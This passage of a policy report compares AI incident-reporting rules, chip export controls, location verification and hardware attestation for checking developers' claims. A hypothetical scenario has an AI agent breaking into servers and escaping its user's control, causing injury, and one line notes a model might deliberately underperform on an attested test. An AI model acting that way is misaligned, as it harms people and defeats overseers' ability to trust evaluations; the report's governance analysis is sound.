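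| China | Public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing; labels on content | 4 hours for larger cyber incidents | 10 million yuan | August 2023; labels since September 2025 |

All three American states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A model that only the EU treats as high-risk enough to report

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion sells its largest model, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, in the EU, the United States and South Korea. In the EU, the company has all the duties for models with systemic risk. In California, New York and Illinois, it is not a frontier developer. In South Korea, it has to label the model's output but has no duties under Article 32.

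At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, the company learns that an agent running on the model has broken into a delivery firm's servers and copied customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $2 million. The table compares this with two variations in which the model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. In the second variation, the agent also escapes its user's control and disables a warehouse safety system, and a worker is badly injured.

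| Reporting rule | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, break-in | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, break-in | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, break-in and injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 6 March | 6 March | 6 March for the break-in, 16 March for the injury |
| California | Voluntary | Probably none | 16 March |
| New York | None | Probably none | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | Voluntary | Probably none | 4 March, 9 a.m. |

In the middle column, the model has passed 10^26 FLOP, but the break-in probably still isn't a critical safety incident, because it caused no injury and far too little damage. The difference between Europe and the American states therefore comes as much from how they define an incident as from the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring more developers under the state laws but would not require anyone to report this break-in.

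American law can still apply to the smaller model. California's Unfair Competition Law has no compute threshold, so the state's attorney general could sue if the company had advertised safeguards it did not have. California and Illinois also encourage voluntary reports on smaller models. A company that has already written a report for the AI Office could send them a shorter version with little extra work, but it should have a lawyer check the text first, because the facts could be used against it in court.

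### How much paperwork one company can reuse

Most of the Western documents overlap. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting as common features of the California, New York and EU rules. A developer could keep one internal file for each of these and produce the different versions from it:

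- **Framework.** The company writes to New York's level of detail and publishes that version, with redactions where the law allows them. The AI Office gets the full text. Harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers and the state laws do not, can go in a separate EU annex. Otherwise the company may turn a promise it made for Europe into one that an American attorney general can enforce.
- **Model Report.** A summary of its risk assessment can serve as the American transparency report. Illinois also wants the summaries in machine-readable form.
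- **Incident record.** The clocks start at slightly different moments, so the simplest rule is to start at the first reasonable suspicion and file within 48 hours. That meets the EU's shortest deadline and all the ordinary American ones. Incidents that endanger life need a separate 24-hour procedure.
- **Training data.** California's AB 2013 requires public information on the data used to train generative AI, whatever the compute. Much of it can come from the same dataset inventory as the EU summary.

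Some duties apply in only one jurisdiction. New York requires a disclosure statement that is mostly about ownership, and South Korea requires a local representative. An outside evaluator's report for the EU cannot replace the Illinois audit, because the evaluator tests the model while the auditor checks the company. These duties take time and money, but none contradicts another, and a company that has done the work the EU requires has already done most of the difficult part.

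### Where the laws really conflict

China's content rules are different because the same answer can be acceptable in one market and unacceptable in another. A chatbot that gives a full account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would fail the Chinese assessment. One that gives European users the Chinese government's approved version might not break any specific EU rule, but a developer that deliberately trained a model to shape political beliefs would have to consider this in its assessment of harmful manipulation.

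The practical solution is to run separate services, putting the Chinese restrictions in filters and instructions around the model in China and leaving them out elsewhere. This is harder with open weights. If the developer trains the restrictions into the model, everyone who downloads it gets them. The problem mainly affects Chinese developers that sell abroad, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

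Chinese and EU labelling rules differ mostly in format. The same image can carry a visible Chinese label, the metadata that China requires and the invisible watermark that the EU's transparency code asks for. Even the rules on logs are compatible if the company keeps the Chinese records separately and deletes its European ones when it no longer needs them.

Chinese regulators can ask a provider to explain the sources, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work. A provider that uses the same model for its Chinese, European and American services would be giving them information about the model behind all three. A developer that considers this information a trade secret, or thinks it could help someone steal or copy the model, may need a separate model for China as well as a separate service.

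## Rules on where AI chips may go and how their location is checked

The Californian chip company in the earlier example must also control where its chips go. The United States requires a licence to send powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, and Congress is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. China objects to American chips that can report their location and has limited the use of foreign chips in its own data centres.

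### How the United States defines a restricted chip

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of products that need an export licence. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. The main test is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation**

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the exporter uses whichever numerical precision gives the highest result. The chips in the earlier training example have a peak speed of 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second. If they reach that speed with 16-bit numbers, their TPP is 16,000.

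The other test is performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could sell smaller chips that are each below the TPP limit, and customers could combine them. Since November 2023, a data-centre chip has been restricted if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
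- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has repeatedly made versions for China that stay within the limits. The first rules, in October 2022, restricted only chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection on its A100 chip, kept the processing speed the same, and sold it as the A800. The United States dropped the connection test a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below two of the limits.

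| Nvidia chip | TPP | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | About 5,000 | Allowed until the 2023 rules |
| H20 | 2,368 | Allowed until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia it needed a licence |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | About 36,000 | Licence needed; above the limit for case-by-case review |

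A limit based on arithmetic doesn't account for memory speed, which often matters more when a finished model is generating text. The H20, for example, has faster memory than the much more powerful H100. The January 2026 rule therefore limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the United States still allowed it into China case by case in early December.

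These rules apply when chips are exported. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they depend on detecting when a buyer passes chips on through another country, but provide no way to detect this. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, was involved in smuggling Nvidia's products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

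### Three chip laws in one defence bill

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Business Times reports that the House's final version contains three chip measures: the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act.

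None of them was law on 9 December. The House had passed an earlier version of the defence bill by 216 to 212 in July (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but both chambers still had to approve the negotiated version. A House vote was possible that week (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Chip Security Act has had broader support than the defence bill, and a House committee approved it by 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*).

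The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. At present, the Commerce Department can grant or refuse licences for such chips at its discretion. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports and make the department require a licence for remote access to AI chips.

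Remote access matters because a Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving them. A licence requirement would make the cloud company identify its customers. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one cloud company can spread its work across several others, so the rule would work best if those companies could compare information.

The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators softened it, but Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The act would affect equipment makers far more than chip designers.

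### What the Chip Security Act covers

The details below come from the version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered in June 2026. Negotiators may have changed some details since, so companies should compare them with the final law.

The June text covers chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and some related codes, and any "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It exempts ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and everything that stays in the United States. A factory that makes chips to another company's design has no duties under the act.

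Because the act uses the export codes, a designer that keeps a chip just below the performance limits might avoid the location checks as well. The Commerce Department could prevent this by treating the chip as substantially similar to a restricted one.

Every covered product that a company exports would need a "chip security mechanism", which lets someone reliably verify that nobody has illegally diverted it to a country such as China. The mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The Commerce Department could accept any of these, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

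- **Inspections.** Auditors visit the approved site periodically and count the chips.
- **Company statements.** An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation the department considers reliable periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. The act calls this an attestation, but it is a statement by a company and not a signed message from a chip. It would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad, because the company making the statement must control the chips continuously, including during repair and disposal.
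- **Location signals.** The chip answers a message from a trusted "landmark" server, and the delay limits how far away it can be.
- **Other methods.** The department can accept anything that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre should contain 10,000 chips but 200 are missing. If inspectors look for 150 randomly chosen serial numbers, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95%:

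**1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95**

That works only if the operator cannot prepare. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a critic with no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice. An operator that knows the date could borrow chips for a day to replace missing ones, or hide chips that should not be there. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without a change to the act.

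### Deadlines and reports of diversion

If the president signed the bill on 18 December 2026, the June text would produce this timetable:

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | 16 July 2027 |
| Department proposes regulations | 270 days | 14 September 2027 |
| Final rule; exported chips need a mechanism | 1 year | 18 December 2027 |
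| Department reports on better mechanisms | 2 years | 18 December 2028 |
| Department may require the better mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment | 18 December 2030 |

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was stricter and set a shorter deadline. It required location verification within 180 days, which on the same assumption would be by 16 June 2027, and did not accept inspections or company statements instead. Rehman suspects that chip industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines, and urges the department to act well before them.

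The reporting rules have also become weaker. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, as Rehman quotes it, required the final rule to make companies report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this duty, which would cover evidence of tampering, such as an attempt to fake a chip's location.

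A failed check would trigger the duty to report, even without proof of smuggling. If a power cut leaves 20 of an operator's chips unable to respond, for example, the check has failed even though the chips are still in their racks. Companies would therefore get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they had to report. The department would also have to clarify who must report, since the designer, the server maker and the data centre's operator may each know only part of what happened.

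Breaking these rules would violate US export control law, under which a wilful offender can face up to $1 million in fines and 20 years in prison. The department could waive the act's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### How a delay limits a chip's location

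A server can report its own position, but its owner can change what it reports. The network address is also weak evidence, because traffic can pass through a computer in another country. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) discusses self-reported locations and network structure, along with a third approach based on delay. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, explains that satellite positioning works for phones and laptops but that AI chips need an alternative. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but satellite signals are weak inside large buildings.

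A delay-based check measures how long a chip takes to pass the identity test described earlier:

1. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its unique private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. An old answer is useless because the number is new each time.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest possible distance.

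The conversion is:

**maximum distance = (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2 × signal speed**

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms) in ordinary optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 ms and signing takes almost no time, the signal travelled for 5 ms each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

| Round trip | Maximum distance in ordinary fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
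|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The last column matters if a smuggler can afford microwave links or hollow-core fibres, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per ms. A cautious regulator would therefore use that speed.

The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip 50 km away may also produce a 10 ms round trip. A smuggler can slow a signal down to make a chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A short delay is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a long one shows very little about where it is.

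The round-trip time needed to rule out China depends on the location. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away. For a data centre just across the border in Malaysia, a 10 ms round trip to a server in Singapore would rule out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even at the higher speed. A server in Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so the round trip would have to be below 1.4 ms at the speed of ordinary fibre, or about 0.9 ms at the higher speed. Landmark servers close to the data centre are therefore far more useful than distant ones.

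### Errors, costs and weak points

The time the chip takes to sign is one source of error. If signing takes 2 ms of a 10 ms round trip, the distance limit falls from 1,000 km to 800 km. But if the server wrongly subtracts 4 ms, it calculates a limit of 600 km for a chip that could be 800 km away. The server should therefore subtract only the shortest time the chip could take to sign.

Network congestion causes the opposite problem by making chips that are where their owners say they are look too far away. The server can send several messages over a day and use the fastest reply. Some checks will still fail. If a company checks 100,000 chips a day and one in a thousand fails, someone has to follow up 100 cases a day, though a single broken cable may explain many of them.

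The direct costs should be small compared with the price of the chips. In a rough calculation with assumed figures, 50 landmark servers at $20,000 each per year and ten engineers at $200,000 each cost $3 million a year. Spread over 500,000 exported chips, that is $6 per chip per year, while an advanced chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate leaves out the cost of investigating failed checks and securing the firmware, and any sales lost because customers don't want chips that report to a foreign server.

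A location check can also fail in ways that better measurement does not solve:

- **Stolen keys.** If someone extracts a chip's private key, another machine can answer from the approved site while the chip is elsewhere. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage to one chip.
- **Silence.** A chip without an internet connection cannot answer. It might be in China, in a secure data centre with no outside network, or in a warehouse.
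- **Untrustworthy servers.** Anyone who controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements, so the operator of the data centre should not run it.
- **Gaps between checks.** A chip that answers once a month can travel a long way in between.
- **Remote users.** The check finds the chip, not the person using it. A chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company rents it.

Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules should make tampering visible, because making it impossible is unrealistic. That standard suits smuggling cases, where authorities mostly need to know which buyer to investigate. If 500 chips sold to one company stop responding to location checks in the same week, an inspector has a good reason to visit. Location signals and inspections are therefore more useful together than alone, although the June text would let the Commerce Department accept just one.

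### What Nvidia's software can do

Nvidia already has part of the technology needed to check where chips are. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

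Customers choose whether to install the location-checking software, and this is the main obstacle to using it for enforcement. An honest cloud company may want to know where all its chips are, for maintenance as much as for export law, but a smuggler would leave the software out. It would work as an enforcement tool only if it were compulsory for exported chips or if the regulator treated chips that never report as suspicious.

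Industry accounts conflict on whether compulsory tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

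Foster has an interest in the act's success. He also said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it. But his account fits the technology better than the association's. The act would accept inspections, which are a tested method, and a delay-based check needs only a protected key, suitable firmware and some servers. The association has a stronger point about scale. No public trial has shown how often such checks would fail across hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries, and a designer with less advanced security features than Nvidia might find the checks harder to add.

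Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect. This would involve disabling chips remotely, which goes well beyond locating them.

### What China demands of chip suppliers

The Chinese government treats tracking as a security threat. On 31 July 2025, less than three months after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. The regulator cited American calls for tracking functions in exported chips and told Nvidia to explain suspected "back doors" (hidden means of access) and submit documents. It published no evidence that the H20 had a back door.

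Nvidia denied it, and has campaigned against such features in the United States too. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The fund, which supports the act, replies that the act explicitly forbids them. The June text says only that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a block on use outside certain areas, or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. It also does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. A Chinese regulator will notice that the text does not prohibit these features.

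China has also limited purchases of foreign chips. In 2025 its authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and that November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Some that were less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration found that products from the American memory maker Micron failed a security review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

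These measures protect China's own chip industry as well as its data, so technical assurances from Nvidia may not be enough to reverse them. But the security concern also has a real basis. Someone who regularly checks the location of chips learns roughly how many a site has and when they are switched on. The designer can also change a chip's behaviour later through a firmware update, and an American company has to obey American orders. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

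### Designing chips for both governments

Suppose the Californian company sells the same chip model to a cloud company in Malaysia and, with a US licence, to an internet company in Shanghai. The June text covers both exports. American officials want to confirm that the Malaysian chips have not gone to China and that the Shanghai chips have not gone to an unapproved user, while Chinese officials want to confirm that the Shanghai chips send nothing to the United States.

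Inspections might not avoid the conflict. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to check exported goods in China. Chinese law also restricts giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement, so a customer in Shanghai might need permission before confirming in writing where its chips are.

| Option | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in every chip | One product; the strongest evidence for US officials | China may block the chip |
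| No check in any chip; inspections and company statements instead | One product; no new function for China to object to | Expensive at many small sites; US officials may want more |
| Location check only in chips sold outside China | Fits both governments' demands most closely | Two versions, which the company must keep apart |
| Check that the customer controls, with published source code | Customers and governments can inspect what it sends | A dishonest customer can switch it off |

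The third option is probably the best for a company that wants both markets, and the June text allows for it because the Commerce Department may set different requirements by region. The two versions could use the same circuits with different firmware. But if anyone could install the Chinese firmware on a Malaysian chip, smugglers would do that first. The company should permanently record the region in each chip at the factory and make the chip's secure boot program reject firmware for the other region.

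The location check would be easier to accept everywhere if it revealed less. The landmark server needs only the chip's identity, a signature and a delay measurement, not details of which model the chip is running or how busy it is. The company could publish the firmware's source code and let outside laboratories confirm that the chip runs that code. In the EU, the function would also have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.

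Chinese officials could still object that a chip with the same circuits might gain a tracking function in a later update. The company could let Chinese customers approve each update, but this would delay security fixes. If that is not enough, the company would have to make a separate chip for China or not sell there.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China for at least 18 months. The conflict would then mainly concern older chips such as the H200, and Chinese companies that rent or own data centres in other countries. A designer starting work on a new chip now should still include the permanent region setting, because it cannot add the setting to chips it has already made. It can write the location firmware after the Commerce Department publishes its rule.

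## Using chips to prove that a developer's statements are true

The AI Office can test a finished model and read its developer's records, but it has no independent measurement of the computation used in training. Ansari's April 2026 review found that regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack such a measurement and rely on developers' own figures. The newer laws in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea don't require anyone to use chips to check those figures either. The location checks in the US defence bill would show a chip's location but not what it computes.

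Suppose the developer of the example model, with 190 billion parameters and 8,192 chips running for 60 days, wants to convince the AI Office of four statements:

- Training took 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and no more.
- The training data came only from the datasets in the developer's inventory.
- The company ran the evaluations in its Model Report on the same model that it released.
- The weights stayed in protected hardware.

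Ordinary business records can support the compute figure. The other statements need evidence from the chips or from saved copies of the model.

### Cloud records and workload classifiers

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. They need this information for billing and maintenance. A regulator that knows the chip-hours and the chip's peak speed can calculate the most computation the customer could have done:

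**11.8 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP**

The example developer's figure is 40% of this maximum, which is plausible for a large training run. If the developer had declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that would have been only 19% of the maximum, and the AI Office could ask what else the chips were used for.

The same calculation can show that a developer that used fewer than 2.8 million chip-hours on these chips must be below the threshold, because 10^25 FLOP takes at least that many. If the chips run twice as fast with less precise numbers, the minimum falls to 1.4 million chip-hours.

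Records from one cloud company don't show what a developer did elsewhere, or whether a particular job was AI training. Programs called workload classifiers address the second problem by inferring the type of work from signals such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chip's cores and memory are. Ansari cites research in which classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

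That figure applies when customers cooperate, and even then it can produce many false alarms. Suppose a computing centre runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 200 are AI training. A classifier that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job would correctly flag 190 training jobs and wrongly flag 490 others. Nobody has systematically tested how well classifiers work when a customer disguises a job. A customer can also split a training run into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training run of BLOOM, an open language model, could be hidden as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

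Electricity meters give a rougher check. The example run averages 10.3 megawatts including cooling, which is hard to overlook, but a climate simulation can use power in much the same way. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest AI training.

### Counting operations on the chip

A counter inside each chip could measure operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

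A more ambitious design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and stops its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or less than 0.5%. Ansari puts the overhead at less than 1% of the chip's area, but doubts that such small blocks have room for circuits that protect against physical attacks.

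A chip would count every operation, but the total used in the AI Act leaves out evaluations and some other work, so even an accurate counter would not produce that total. If the counters on all 8,192 chips add up to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer attributes 3 × 10^24 of that to evaluations, the AI Office needs separate evidence of what the chips were running. It also needs evidence linking the count to a particular model, because the same chips may train several.

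### How attestation works

Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware, can supply evidence about the software. The process described in Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, Nvidia permanently stores a private signing key in the chip. No software or firmware can read it.
2. When a protected job starts, the AI chip reports its own state. The server's main processor computes hashes of the software loaded into the virtual machine, the isolated software environment that will run the job.
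3. The hardware signs this evidence and sends it to a verification service, which compares it with a list of known good values.
4. If everything matches, a key service releases the key that decrypts the model weights.
5. The job runs inside a trusted execution environment, out of the data centre operator's reach.

This is the best available evidence that weights stayed protected. Nvidia explains that a model can remain encrypted until the check succeeds, so the developer could give the AI Office a log of every time the decryption key was released. If the log lists 300 releases, all to environments that passed the check, the operators of those servers should never have been able to read the weights.

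The log doesn't cover copies that the developer made before encrypting the model, or copies on hardware without this protection, and a thief would choose the least protected copy. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Google's TPU chips did not yet support this protection, and that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

Attestation usually happens once, when the job starts. It shows which program began running, and that program then has to record anything else the regulator wants to know. For example, an approved training program could count its steps, leaving out evaluations, and sign the total at the end. The AI Office would first need to inspect the program's code, because a valid signature does not reveal a counting mistake.

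### Proving which model took a test

A provider could test one version of a model and release another, by mistake or on purpose. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to rule this out without making the developer reveal its weights or the evaluator reveal its questions:

1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. A trusted execution environment starts from published software, creates an encryption key and proves by attestation that the key is its own.
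3. The developer encrypts the model for this environment and uploads it. The evaluator does the same with the test.
4. The environment computes a hash of the model and a hash of the test, runs the test, and produces a single overall score.
5. It signs a statement that links the two hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When the model is in use, another protected environment loads it only if its hash matches the log. The environment can then sign each answer as coming from the tested model.

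The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Because the prototype used ordinary processors, it ran at only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip.

By the paper's figures, protection raised the cost to 2.2 times that of the same number of unprotected processor cores, and unprotected processors cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip. The complete prototype cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, based on prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. These costs are a poor guide to what a system would cost today, because newer AI chips can run the protected environment themselves.

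The protocol proves that a certain test produced a certain score, but it can't show that the test was a good one. If the model deliberately performed badly, the log would contain an authentic but misleading result. The hash also changes with every update, even a harmless one. Schnabl and colleagues partly solve this by attesting the conversion from a full model to a compressed one, so that a reader of the log can connect the two versions.

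The proof also needs to cover safeguards outside the model, because a company could pass a test with strict filters and then sell the same weights without them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). A provider could add its filters to such a list.

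### Can the protection cover a whole training run?

Ansari's review states that confidential computing on AI chips, the technology behind these protected environments, does not yet support jobs that use several chips. That is out of date. The statement comes from a 2025 report, and Nvidia's current products go further:

| Nvidia hardware | Chips in one protected environment |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200, in a special mode | 8 |
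| B200 and B300 | 8, with encrypted links between them |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, plus 36 main processors |

Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the multi-chip modes for the H100, H200 and B200. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, as the first to protect a whole rack in this way. The system has since entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

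Ansari's review considers attestation more suitable for small, well-defined jobs than for an entire frontier training run. This conclusion is stronger than the reason the review gives for it. The example run would need 1,024 protected servers with eight chips each, or 114 Vera Rubin racks, all constantly exchanging data. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a B200 system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and explain that its protected chips cannot send data directly to chips in another server. The data has to pass through the main processors over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June covered Nvidia's solution for several servers, but there are no public measurements of a large training run that uses it.

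Within one server, the cost is moderate. Asad and Grunseid ran each job with protection on and off, using between one and eight of the server's B200 chips:

| Job | Chips used | Slowdown with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, well-configured software | 1 to 8 | About 1 to 3% |
| Generating text, poorly configured software | 1 | About 35 to 39% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 10 to 13% |
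| Training a dense model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

Nearly all of the training slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between chips. If the example run took 13% longer, it would last about eight more days and cost an extra $3.8 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Encrypting traffic between servers would add more time and cost.

The two researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but their figures for text generation are close to Nvidia's. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and its published results on the B300 show throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. Neither set of tests examined whether the protection resists attack.

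### Replaying parts of a training run

A developer can also prove how it trained a model by letting an inspector repeat some of the work. Jia and colleagues proposed this as "proof of learning", and Shavit adapted it for regulators, as Ansari explains. A practical version would have these steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights. It also records which data the model processed between snapshots, and in what order.
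2. It immediately sends the regulator a hash of each snapshot and data record, so it cannot rewrite the history later.
3. After training, the inspector picks several intervals at random.
4. For each interval, the inspector loads the first snapshot on a computer that both sides trust, and repeats the training with the recorded code and data.
5. The result should match the next snapshot, apart from tiny rounding differences.

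The example developer's two-hourly copies divide the run into 720 intervals. Suppose it invented the records for 5% of them. If the inspector replays 50, the chance of catching at least one false record is about 92%:

**1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92**

Replaying 50 two-hour intervals would take 7% of the original computation and cost about $2 million. If the developer saved a snapshot every ten minutes instead, replaying 50 intervals would cost about $170,000, but the weights would fill 3.3 million gigabytes rather than 270,000. The developer would also have to store the training software's internal state, which can be larger than the weights.

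Replay is much better at confirming the bulk of a training run than at finding one small dataset. If the developer used a newspaper's articles in a single interval and left them out of the records, 50 random replays would have a 7% chance of including that interval. A rights holder would learn more from an attested program that searched the complete training data for the newspaper's domain and signed a yes-or-no answer. The AI Office would still need to know that the program had searched all the data, and replays could help confirm this.

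A regulator that tolerates the rounding differences leaves some room for cheating. Ansari reports that current schemes have no proof of security and that no production system can handle a frontier training run. Replay also confirms only the training that the developer declared. The regulator should always compare the hash of the final snapshot with that of the released model, because the two would differ if the developer had trained the model further on other chips after that snapshot.

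*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only three would rerun declared work, while seven would use on-site inspectors.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most comprehensive proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor". All instructions and data going into or out of the chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect them.

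Guarantee processors on different chips could exchange authenticated messages and add up their records. For the example model, they could confirm that training took less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP without revealing the exact total or any detail of the method. They could also support negative statements that a replay of declared training can't prove, such as the claim that nobody has ever used a certain group of chips to train a model above 10^25 FLOP.

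If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the chip's private key. The chip then can't sign anything, so an inspector would notice the tampering. The circuit could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building FlexHEG parts into new chips, adding them to existing chips, and using the network card as the point of control. Nobody has manufactured a FlexHEG and tested it against physical attacks. Ansari also notes that the published designs do not address how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a second processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support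 simpler rules.

### How close these methods are to use

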